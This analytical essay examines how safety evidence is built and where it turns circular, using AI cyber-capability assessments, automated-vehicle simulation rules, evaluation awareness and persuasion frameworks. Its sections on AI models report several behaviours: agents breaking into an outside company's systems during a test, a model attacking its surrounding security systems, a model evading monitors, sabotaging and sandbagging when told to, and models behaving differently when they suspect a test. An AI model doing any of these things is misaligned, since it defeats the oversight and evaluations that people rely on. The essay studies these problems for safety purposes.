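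Experts then led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It judged the safeguards good enough for release and launched the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

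The expert assessments fit the threshold much better than ExploitBench does, because they involved unknown flaws in well-defended software. They still required judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. Here, that judgement led to stronger safeguards. A judgement that a model is below a threshold, as with Opus 4.6, deserves more scrutiny, because if it is wrong, the safeguards tied to that threshold may never start.

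### Safeguards as a precaution

AI companies can reply that they do not have to wait for a definite answer before they act, and OpenAI did not wait with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that early results meant it could not rule out the Critical level. It was already moving the model into more isolated test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and pausing internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. It announced its final conclusion 25 days later.

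OpenAI was also responding to a security incident in which AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and the largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

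The company used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it didn't monitor some runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all testing that involves tools. Like the new bolt inspections, this monitoring no longer depends on someone first judging where the danger is.

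Precaution means that a mistaken or delayed test result does not leave a dangerous model unprotected. Its drawbacks include delayed research and, as OpenAI warns users, interruptions to legitimate work. It also makes the decision depend much more on whether the safeguards work, and tests of safeguards have limits too.

In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still succeeded against the model's own refusals. If an attacker had the same 8.5% chance on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success:

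1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This is not an estimate for the released product, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and adds other protections, such as separate programs that detect misuse. But it shows why a refusal rate for single requests is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a harder test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

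Tests of safeguards can become too easy as well. OpenAI retired two of its older tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models scored too well on them. On a test of whether users could override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. That score shows that Astra resists the attacks in the test, but not how it would handle better ones.

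After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

In the monitoring system, too, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. Even so, monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and running the full investigation on everything would take more. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the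 alarm was false. An unresolved alert is therefore enough to stop the work, whereas in Boeing's factory work continued unless somebody raised a problem. However, this rule applies only after the detectors have flagged something.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol through its written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade detection, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The monitors may therefore have less misbehavior to detect in Astra, but when they raise no flag, that is weaker evidence than it would be for Sol that none occurred.

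## Evidence that relies on another pillar to vouch for it

A monitor that raises no alarm is evidence of safety only if somebody has shown that it would detect a problem. Many other results also depend on a second pillar. Engineers can rely on a simulated drive only if physical tests have shown that the simulator is realistic. They can rely on an AI model's good behaviour in a test only if the model would behave the same way outside it. This arrangement is normal and often sound, but it goes wrong when the pillar used to validate a method also depends on that method.

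Suppose a simulation team reports that a car handles 10,000 situations safely, and cites 50 track tests as proof that its simulator is realistic. The track team chose those 50 because the simulator rated them the most dangerous. If the simulator wrongly rates some kind of situation as safe, the simulation team will report that the car handles it, and the track team will have no reason to test it. Both teams have followed their procedures, but nobody has checked the situations the simulator gets wrong.

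When two teams pass a question back and forth, the file contains no data on it. A circular validation is harder to notice because the file contains plenty of data from both teams, and the data agree.

### Circles and cross-checks

The value of a simulated pass depends on v, the probability that the simulator is realistic for the situation in question. Suppose an assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car can handle that situation. To keep the sums simple, assume that a realistic simulator passes the car only if it can cope, that an unrealistic one always passes it, and that the simulator's realism has nothing to do with the car's ability. The overall chance of a pass is 0.8v + (1 − v), so after a pass, the assessor's confidence should be:

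0.8 / (1 − 0.2v)

Confidence rises to 98% if v is 90%, but only to 89% if v is 50%, and it stays at 80% if v is zero. Only evidence from outside the simulator can raise v, because an unrealistic simulator would pass the car no matter how many times the simulation was run.

This suggests a way to tell harmful circularity from useful cross-checking. For a single claim about one situation, a reviewer can assume the simulator is wrong in that situation and see what evidence remains. If none remains, the validation is circular for that claim, however much data supports the simulator elsewhere.

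Two pillars can depend on each other without harm. A simulation team may use track measurements to adjust its simulator, use the simulator to suggest new track tests, and correct it when the results differ from its predictions. Each round adds a measurement that did not come from the simulator and could have shown it to be wrong.

### How a simulation earns its credibility

European law sets out how a manufacturer must justify its simulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for uses such as driving within a fixed area or parking themselves. The provisions described here are from the text adopted in 2022, which the Commission has since amended. The regulation requires a credibility assessment, a check that the simulation matches reality well enough for its results to count as evidence. In outline,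 the manufacturer has to:

1. State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are.
2. Document the training and experience of the people who validate and use it.
3. Check the software for errors and find out which inputs affect the results most.
4. Run matching scenarios in the simulator and in reality, and show that the results agree closely enough.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary.

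All this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the authority. A successful assessment defines an envelope, the range of conditions in which simulated results can support approval.

The matching scenarios allow a few physical tests to support the results of many simulated ones. The manufacturer must choose enough of them to support the conclusion that the simulator will perform "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A simulator that was valid only for scenarios already staged on a track would save no work, but the track tests cannot directly prove that it is valid for any others.

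The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) warns in its guidance that the available real-world data limit the range in which a simulator has been validated, and asks manufacturers to state how far beyond that range they intend to use it. They should also validate the simulator on different scenarios from those they used to calibrate it. Calibration means adjusting the simulator until it matches measurements, so checking it against the same measurements would mainly show that the adjustment worked.

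The JRC trusts models built on physics more than models fitted to past data. Braking follows well-understood laws, so tests at 30 and 50 km/h are good evidence of how a car will brake at 40, but no comparable law describes how well a neural network will recognise a raised hand as the light fades.

The number of physical tests matters too, sometimes in an unhelpful way. One of the JRC's suggested methods is a t-test, which starts by assuming that the simulator is accurate and rejects this only if the measurements differ from it significantly. Suppose the simulator predicts that a car will stop 2.0 metres before a crossing. On the track it stops 1.5 metres before it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. For N runs:

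t = (2.0 − 1.5) × √N / 0.4

With three runs, t is 2.2, below the critical value of 4.3 at the usual 5% significance level, so the simulator passes. With 30 runs, t is 6.8, above the critical value of 2.0, so it fails. The simulator's error is half a metre in both cases, so a manufacturer that does less track testing is more likely to pass. It would be safer to make the manufacturer show that the error is below a stated limit, which is harder with fewer runs. The regulation partly does this by requiring a justified tolerance for the difference between simulation and reality.

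The JRC distinguishes four uses of simulation: getting to know the system, choosing critical points to test, replacing some physical tests, and replacing all of them. The regulation rules out approval based on simulation alone. Using a simulator to choose test points can make the evidence circular, even if the simulation results don't count directly towards approval, because the track team may not test the conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

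The guidance also includes a scale, adapted from NASA, for how strongly a simulation influences a decision. The highest rating applies when nobody has data from the real system, a similar system or another simulation, which is also when engineers have the least to check the simulator against.

### The officer at dusk

Good agreement can mislead, as the example of a police officer stepping out from behind a van shows. The European Commission's regulation includes a road test in which an officer instructs the car to stop, and it requires tests in different environmental conditions. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must demonstrate to the authority's satisfaction that the car remains under safe control. A manufacturer that has run the officer test only in daylight might therefore use simulation for dusk.

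Suppose its simulated car has perfect perception, meaning that it recognises everything within range of its sensors. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, permits this assumption in its virtual tests of crash avoidance. The assumption is reasonable for questions about braking and steering, but it removes the main difficulty from a question about visibility.

The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when the officer steps out 30 metres ahead with a raised hand. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is:

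13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

The car stops 7 metres short of the officer. The track team stages this in daylight, repeats it at several speeds and on wet and dry surfaces, and gets results within a few centimetres of the simulator's.

A second simulator could be identical except that at dusk the car recognises the officer only from 20 metres, and so hits the officer at about 22 km/h. Both simulators make the same predictions for every daylight test, so the track results support them equally, and no number of further daylight tests could show which is right.

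A single test at dusk would be cheap and could come close to settling which simulator is right, but somebody has to think of running it. Suppose an assessor considers the two simulators equally likely to be right. The car would always stop in time at dusk if the original were right, but in only 5% of tests if the rival were. If the car does stop, the assessor can be about 95% confident in the original simulator (0.5 / 0.525).

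The simulator assumes perfect perception, so the simulated car stops 7 metres short at dusk just as it does at noon. If the simulation team sends the track team the scenarios with the smallest safety margins, dusk will not stand out. The file will then accurately describe a validated simulator and a systematic choice of track tests, but it will contain no evidence on whether the car can see the officer.

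The team could avoid this circular reasoning by choosing a test on some other basis, such as a list of lighting conditions in the operational design domain. It could also use camera recordings from ordinary evening drives to check from how far away the car recognises people. That would test perception separately, without anyone stepping out in front of a car.

### What the auditor can verify

An auditor can find the gap by reading the documentation, but can't learn from it whether the car detects the officer at dusk. The manufacturer must list its validation scenarios and the limits of their parameters, and the auditor can compare these with the conditions in which the car will operate. If the scenarios cover only daylight and the car will run in the evening, the simulator's evening results are extrapolations. The auditor can also check that the results came from the documented version of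 the simulator and that the measurements support the claimed agreement.

The authority must assess the simulator's documentation, but it can choose whether to run its own physical tests to check the simulator. It is not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own. The manufacturer also defines how closely the simulator must agree with reality, subject to the authority's review. The JRC explains that simulators vary too much for anyone to set meaningful thresholds for all of them. That is a fair reason, but it means the manufacturer proposes the standard its own simulator must meet.

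The European scheme has better protection where the authority tests the car itself. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and other test parameters, and must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests. This evidence doesn't depend on the simulator unless the authority uses the simulator's results to choose the tests. After approval, the manufacturer must show every year that the car's performance on the road matches the earlier assessment.

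UN News reported in June 2026 that the new UN rules also require a credibility check on virtual tests. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the draft of UN Regulation 185 makes assessors verify that virtual, track and road results are together "sufficient to support the ADS safety case claims". Foretellix, which supplies software for testing automated cars, takes this to mean that if one pillar leaves a gap, another must close it or the manufacturer must justify the gap. That would help with the officer at dusk, provided the assessor does not accept the simulator's own result as closing the gap.

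The *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), dated 13 November 2026, gives more detail on test environments, the structure of the safety case and the evidence manufacturers should provide. It is not yet in force, but the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes a procedure for cases where the assessor's own test suggests that the car broke a requirement. The manufacturer would repeat the test. If it got the same result, it would develop a remedy. If not, the two parties would discuss the difference and agree on what to do next. Repeating the test is good practice because the assessor may have made a mistake. But an independent test is most valuable when it contradicts the manufacturer's evidence, so the authority should be ready to refuse approval if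 the difference remains unexplained.

Regulators have not settled how good a simulator must be. In May 2026, up to 55 specialists attended a workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. They still needed to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors should have, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). A forthcoming ISO standard will give criteria for assessing whole virtual test environments, but it will not cover the validation of individual models, such as the sensor model that contained the error in the dusk example.

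### How well simulated results carry over to the road

Nobody has a general figure for how often a car that passes in simulation would also pass in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. About 94% of the studies reported some form of validation or measurement, but most did not measure whether simulated and real tests lead to the same safety verdict.

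Of the studies surveyed, 107 compared what sensors or perception software detected, and 96 compared driving behaviour such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight of those reported how often the car passed or failed a test or how often its automated system disengaged. Only three studies used measures from all four of the survey's main groups: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

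Making a simulation more realistic in one respect may have little effect on the test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that more realistic images can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to its braking limit. They also cite experiments in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Even simulators that agree with each other may not match reality, since they may share the same simplifications.

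They recommend that researchers run matching tests in simulation and reality and report all four combinations of results. An invented set of 1,000 scenarios shows why:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 950 | 20 |
| Simulated car fails | 10 | 20 |

The results agree in 97% of scenarios, mostly easy ones that almost any simulator would get right, but the simulation missed 20 of the 40 real failures. It also raised ten false alarms, which waste engineers' time, but the missed failures are more serious because they could reach the road. A manufacturer that reports only the overall agreement hides how many failures the simulation missed, which matters most to an authority.

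The survey covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so carmakers may have better unpublished comparisons. An authority can ask for them. Until it sees them, it should not assume that a validated simulator is equally good at finding every kind of failure.

### When an AI model suspects a test

Developers of AI models also need to know whether test results apply to ordinary use. Their problem is harder in one respect, because the model may recognise the test and act differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, when they showed that leading models could tell test transcripts apart from ones that resembled real use.

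In a typical behaviour test, researchers give the model an opportunity to do something harmful and record what it does. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, they haven't observed how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model frequently said it was aware of being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would act as its developer intended. Apollo was right to admit this instead of answering an easier question. But Anthropic decides when to release its models, so Apollo's admission could not by itself delay the release until someone found a better method.

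*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that researchers have also observed evaluation awareness in models from Google and OpenAI, and in models that anyone can download.

An invented example shows how a low rate of misbehaviour in tests can mislead. Suppose a test measures how often a model uses files that it has no permission to use, and the result is 3% of scenarios. Very different models could produce that figure. One might misuse files in 3% of scenarios whether or not it suspects a test. Another might suspect a test in 90% of scenarios, misuse files in only 1% of those, and do so in 21% of the rest:

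0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.03

The second model would be much more dangerous in use if it rarely suspected a test there.

Frequent mentions of a possible test do not prove that a model behaves differently as a result. It may mention the possibility without concluding that it is being tested, or without changing what it does.

Even so, it leaves an evaluator with little to compare. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases, but in 950 of them it considers that it might be in a test. If all 1,000 cases were representative of real use, the evaluator could claim with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in such use. If only the other 50 are representative, the limit rises to 6% (3/50). Those 50 may also be unusual in some other way, such as being simpler.

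How often the model suspects a test during real use matters as much as how often it does so during tests, because the danger lies in the difference between the two rates. If the rates were equal and the model acted on its suspicion in the same way in both settings, the suspicion would do little to make tests unrepresentative. A developer therefore needs to measure both rates and compare them.

### Looking beyond behaviour

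A developer that cannot fully trust behaviour tests can examine the model's internals, its written reasoning, and its behaviour in use. Evidence from each also rests on an assumption that somebody has to check.

Researchers can study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If they find a pattern that corresponds to "this is a test", they can weaken it and see whether the model behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) found that intervening on activations can reduce test-specific behaviour and make a model act more as it would in real use. With this method, researchers no longer depend on the model failing to notice the test.

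The method assumes that the researchers have found the right pattern and that weakening it changes little else. They usually have to check both assumptions by looking at the model's behaviour. If the model behaves well after the intervention, it may be safe, or the intervention may have missed part of what the model uses to recognise tests. The researchers cannot tell which from good behaviour alone, so they need cases where they know the answer by other means.

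Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is easier to read than activations and can reveal suspicions or plans that the final answer does not. A suspicion stated in the reasoning is good evidence that the model is suspicious. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because this counts only if the model writes down the considerations that affect what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns awareness of being evaluated that a reader of the reasoning would miss. A newer model can also be harder to monitor through its reasoning than the one before it, as OpenAI found with Astra.

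Monitoring a model in use relies on real tasks, so nobody has to make an artificial situation convincing. But it depends on the monitor noticing harmful behaviour. Developers can check this by staging harmful actions and seeing whether the monitor detects them. If the tested model carries out the staged actions, however, developers must assume that those actions resemble what it would do unprompted.

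A developer that combines these methods carelessly reasons in a circle. It trusts the behaviour test because the model's reasoning contained no suspicion of being tested, the reasoning because the activations showed nothing unusual, and its reading of the activations because the model behaved well in tests. As with the simulator and the track tests, each method has produced real data and the data agree, but all of it could also have come from a model that recognised the tests without saying so in its reasoning, in a way the researchers had not learned to detect.

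The Singapore Consensus suggests a more direct remedy: removing the cues that reveal a test. It also recommends making tests harder to game and monitoring models more closely during them. More realistic tests would help even if researchers never fully understood a model's internals. But a developer still has to show that a test is realistic enough, and a model's failure to voice suspicion isn't enough to prove it.

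### When imperfect methods can support each other

If regulators accepted evidence only from fully validated methods, they would have to reject nearly all of it. A defender of multi-pillar assessment can fairly reply that methods with different weaknesses can still support each other. A simulator with a crude camera model and a track available only in daylight may each be inadequate alone, but together with camera recordings from evening drives they might answer the question about the officer at dusk.

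This reply is right under certain conditions:

1. Each method contributes some evidence that does not depend on the others being right.
2. The evidence concerns the situation in question, or there is a good reason to extend it that far.
3. The methods could have disagreed, and somebody decided beforehand what would count as disagreement.
4. At least some of the checks use cases with a known answer.
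5. Somebody has to act when the methods conflict.

The camera recordings meet the first two conditions because they show how far away the car recognises people at dusk, whatever the simulator assumes. To meet the third, the simulation team should write down its prediction before seeing the recordings. If the team then adjusts the simulator to match the recordings, it has only calibrated the simulator and needs fresh recordings to test it. The pillars' weaknesses also have to differ in practice, since pillars often have trouble with the same questions.

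Engineers can easily get a known answer for a car by measuring where it stopped, but researchers have to create one for an AI model's hidden tendencies. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it, by methods that included studying the model's internals, testing its behaviour and searching its training data. The team that failed could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

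That is evidence that the methods can support each other, because the researchers knew the answer independently and any team could have got it wrong. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to recognise tests during ordinary training, because a trait that researchers train into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one nobody intended. Four teams examining one model are also too few to show how often the methods would fail.

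## Questions left for a later stage or placed outside the framework

Sometimes rules are due before there is an agreed way to answer a safety question. The people writing the rules can postpone the question, keeping it in the scheme to be answered later, or exclude it on the grounds that another policy, team or law covers it. Suppose a city lets driverless taxis operate before anyone has agreed how to test their response to police hand signals. The city postpones the question if it promises a test by 2028, and excludes it if it calls hand signals a matter for traffic law.

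Postponing a question or placing it outside the framework can be reasonable, since a scheme that had to answer everything first would never start. Postponement is sound if any harm in the meantime is reversible and the deadline is real, meaning that missing it has consequences. The expiry of a taxi licence in 2028 is a real deadline, but a target date for a draft rule isn't, because the taxis keep driving if the drafters are late. Exclusion is sound if everyone can identify who takes over the question and that party has to produce evidence. Reversibility matters here too, because people may go on believing that someone else is handling the question until there is an accident.

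### Which scenarios are critical?

Experts working on guidance for the new UN rules on automated driving could not agree on how to judge a scenario's criticality, which is roughly how close it brings the car to a crash. That judgment affects which scenarios a manufacturer or authority chooses to test. The sub-group on testing considered several options, but none won consensus, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the guidance on this point, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a notice from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the work. The notice instead refers readers to UNECE's *Guidelines and recommendations for Automated Driving System safety requirements* (2024) and describes the topic as "already covered" there.

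The 2024 document probably doesn't settle the question. It covers scenarios, and DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) says the UN work on an early draft approached them from several angles. But the sub-group's members already had the document when they proposed their options, and they would have had little to argue about if it had told them how to rank scenarios. Its stated purpose is also to inform people who write regulations, so an authority can't hold a manufacturer to it.

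*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) lists many measures that experts can choose from, including several based on time alone. Two sensible measures, such as distance headway and time to collision, can rank the same situations in opposite order. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision is that gap divided by the speed at which the car is closing it.

Suppose a car follows 15 metres behind a lorry, with both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite, although the car is only half a second behind. Another car, also at 30 metres per second, is 60 metres behind a lorry doing 10. Its time to collision is:

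60 / (30 − 10) = 3 seconds

The first car is in more danger when judged by headway, but the second is in more danger when judged by time to collision. A manufacturer that chose its tests by time to collision could leave out tailgating altogether.

The European Commission compared distance headway and time to collision on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The score is the chance that a measure rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving. Both measures are useful, but each gets a fair number of cases wrong. The recordings are also of human drivers, and automated cars may get into dangerous situations in different ways.

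Deleting the guidance changes little in law, because it creates no new obligations. A manufacturer still has to justify its choice of scenarios in the safety case, and the authority can still reject it. But authorities may accept different measures, and countries in the 1958 agreement generally recognise each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland's representative asked in January 2026 whether a paragraph on authorities' competencies also applied to a country that receives an approval granted elsewhere. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

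One country therefore has someone responsible for deciding whether a particular car faced the right tests, but nobody is required to set a general definition of "critical". BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISO 34505, may be a better place to refer that question. According to BSI, it describes methods and criteria for evaluating test cases, including by criticality. An authority could ask manufacturers to follow it or explain why they used something else.

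### What the second phase has to settle

The UN working party adopted terms of reference for a second phase of work in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts expect at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

Those dates are for drafts. If nothing blocks it, the first version of UN Regulation 185 will have taken about a year to go from the working party into force. At the same pace, the final amendments would take effect in early 2030, three years after authorities can start approving cars. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 150 million miles in those three years.

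Transition periods could add further delay. A separate UN group is revising the rules on automatic emergency braking, and it agreed in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians are a priority. It plans for the new rules to enter into force in September 2028, followed by a transition of two to three years.

One subject for the second phase is end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does the whole task from perception to decisions. In October 2026, Japan's experts listed its benefits, such as more flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. They were also concerned that engineers can see little of how the model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then consider amendments.

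In a later update, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported a common view among governments and industry that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be a special case. This makes sense for the car's behaviour, since a car should stop for a police officer whatever software it runs. The evidence may differ, though, because an end-to-end model may have no separate step that reports a detected person, so engineers would have to infer from the braking when the car had recognised one. Japan's update leaves explainability open and proposes moving on to discuss requirements.

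A British paper from October sorts remote support into four categories: remote staff may switch off the automated system, watch over a fleet, give information to a car that is still driving itself, or drive the car remotely. The paper proposes agreeing on definitions first, in a supplement that adds no requirements. Rules for what the car must do when expected help doesn't arrive might come later.

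A driverless taxi that can't interpret an officer's gesture at a junction may request help from a remote assistant. If the connection drops, the taxi has to wait or act on an uncertain interpretation of the gesture.

UNECE's *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists remote assistance among existing items that need improvement, while an earlier UNECE list put it among items the original rules did not address. This may just be tidier sorting, but someone reading only the later list could conclude that the rules already cover remote assistance.

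In October, the European Commission listed how to test whether a safety case is suitable among the matters needing further consideration. This is the most awkward open question because the UN rules rely so heavily on the safety case. Authorities own it because they can refuse a weak case, but without an agreed method, two careful authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same file. A second British paper identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. It leaves open whether to keep, align, simplify, move or remove the section on assessment.

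Individual countries don't have to wait for the second phase. China's representative told the working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. NHTSA, the American regulator, is updating its guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance, safety cases and encounters with emergency responders. The guidance is voluntary, however, and NHTSA is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.

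GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants in the workshops on putting the rules into practice may also submit questions, and that the workshops can send proposed amendments to the experts. Someone can therefore raise a forgotten question again, but the workshops can't make a manufacturer produce evidence.

### What monitoring can catch in the meantime

Until the amendments arrive, in-service monitoring is the main way to discover that a postponed question had a bad answer. It works best when a claim is badly wrong. Suppose a safety case claims at most one serious collision per 10 million miles, but the true rate is one per million. After 5 million miles, the authority would have an 88% chance of seeing at least three collisions. If the claim were true, that chance would be only 1.4%, so the authority would have good reason to step in. By then, though, about five serious collisions would probably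 have happened.

Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If the true rate were only twice the claimed rate, the chance of three or more collisions in the same distance would be about 8%.

What else monitoring can reveal depends on the question:

| Postponed question | What monitoring may show | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios are critical | A crash in a situation nobody tested | Close calls that meet no reporting threshold |
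| End-to-end driving | That a model made a dangerous mistake | Why it did so, and whether retraining removed the cause |
| Remote support | A car stranded without help, if its data show this | A car that guessed correctly this time |
| Suitability of the safety case | A crash that contradicts a claim | A weak argument that luck has protected so far |

The rules on monitoring also need work. Britain's list of problems for the second phase includes a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and the lack of any provision for recording when remote staff switch off the automated system. The European Commission has proposed clearer, measurable reporting criteria, indicators that pick up near misses and risky behaviour, and an explicit link between monitoring results, corrective action and a review of the approval. It also wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan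 for failures that affect a whole fleet, a particular danger when every car runs the same software.

These are good proposals, but they also belong to the second phase. The drafters have therefore postponed some questions until 2028 or later, along with improvements to the system meant to catch problems before then. Where a wrong answer to one of those questions could kill a pedestrian, an authority would do better to demand evidence now.

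### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies have differed over whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion, the danger that models could change what people believe or how they vote. OpenAI tracked it under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, until April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns it to the Model Spec (a description of how OpenAI's models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning or lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

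OpenAI wanted the framework to concentrate on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It didn't explain in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, since people usually change their opinions gradually and can change them back. But a manipulated election is hard to undo, even if voters later change their minds.

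Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that, after the change, OpenAI might treat persuasion either as an issue for society and regulators or as part of its own guidelines on developing and using models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which cover possible severe risks that do not yet meet the five criteria. The objection is fair, because keeping persuasion there would have kept the question inside the framework while OpenAI worked on a test.

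That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, because models with strong manipulative abilities could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour. The threshold covers systematic and substantial changes in "identified high stakes contexts". A representative said the company had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

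In the manipulation test that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and explain the experiment to them. The company assesses both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

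Such tests are feasible but can need many people. Suppose attitudes run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

15.7 × 25² / 5² ≈ 390 people

For a shift of 2 points, which could still decide a close election, the number rises to about 2,450. Persuasion can therefore be measured, but a company that releases models every few weeks may find it expensive to repeat the experiment for every release.

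### Who has to produce evidence on manipulation?

OpenAI left persuasion to its *Model Spec*, its restrictions on political use and its investigations of misuse. These are not well suited to owning the question, because none of them requires OpenAI to show how persuasive a model is before releasing it. The *Model Spec* (2025) states how OpenAI's models should behave, and the company acknowledges there that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The restrictions on political use bind customers, not the company's testers, and investigators look for misuse after release.

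Manipulation has since returned to a formal OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as one of four systemic risks alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. The document publicly summarizes the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that code is probably a large part of why manipulation is back.

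For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be, and sets out three tiers of capability. For manipulation, it has no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. In effect, OpenAI has postponed the question without setting a date for an answer. It promises to reassess the framework at least once a year, but it could do so and still have no test for manipulation.

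OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring. Laboratory tests of individual conversations can't show whether someone is running an influence operation, which depends on fake accounts, money and an audience as well as a persuasive model. However, monitoring can't easily show whether the people reached changed their minds, and a company can usually investigate only the use of its own products. A company therefore needs testing to measure how persuasive a model is, as well as monitoring to find out who is exploiting it.

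The framework names the responsible companies. OpenAI Ireland Limited must comply with the EU code, and its board oversees systemic risk there, while OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. European regulators therefore know which company to ask for evidence. But OpenAI's rule is to hold back a model if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which it decides by reviewing the risk tiers. Manipulation has no tiers, so it is unclear what result would delay a release.

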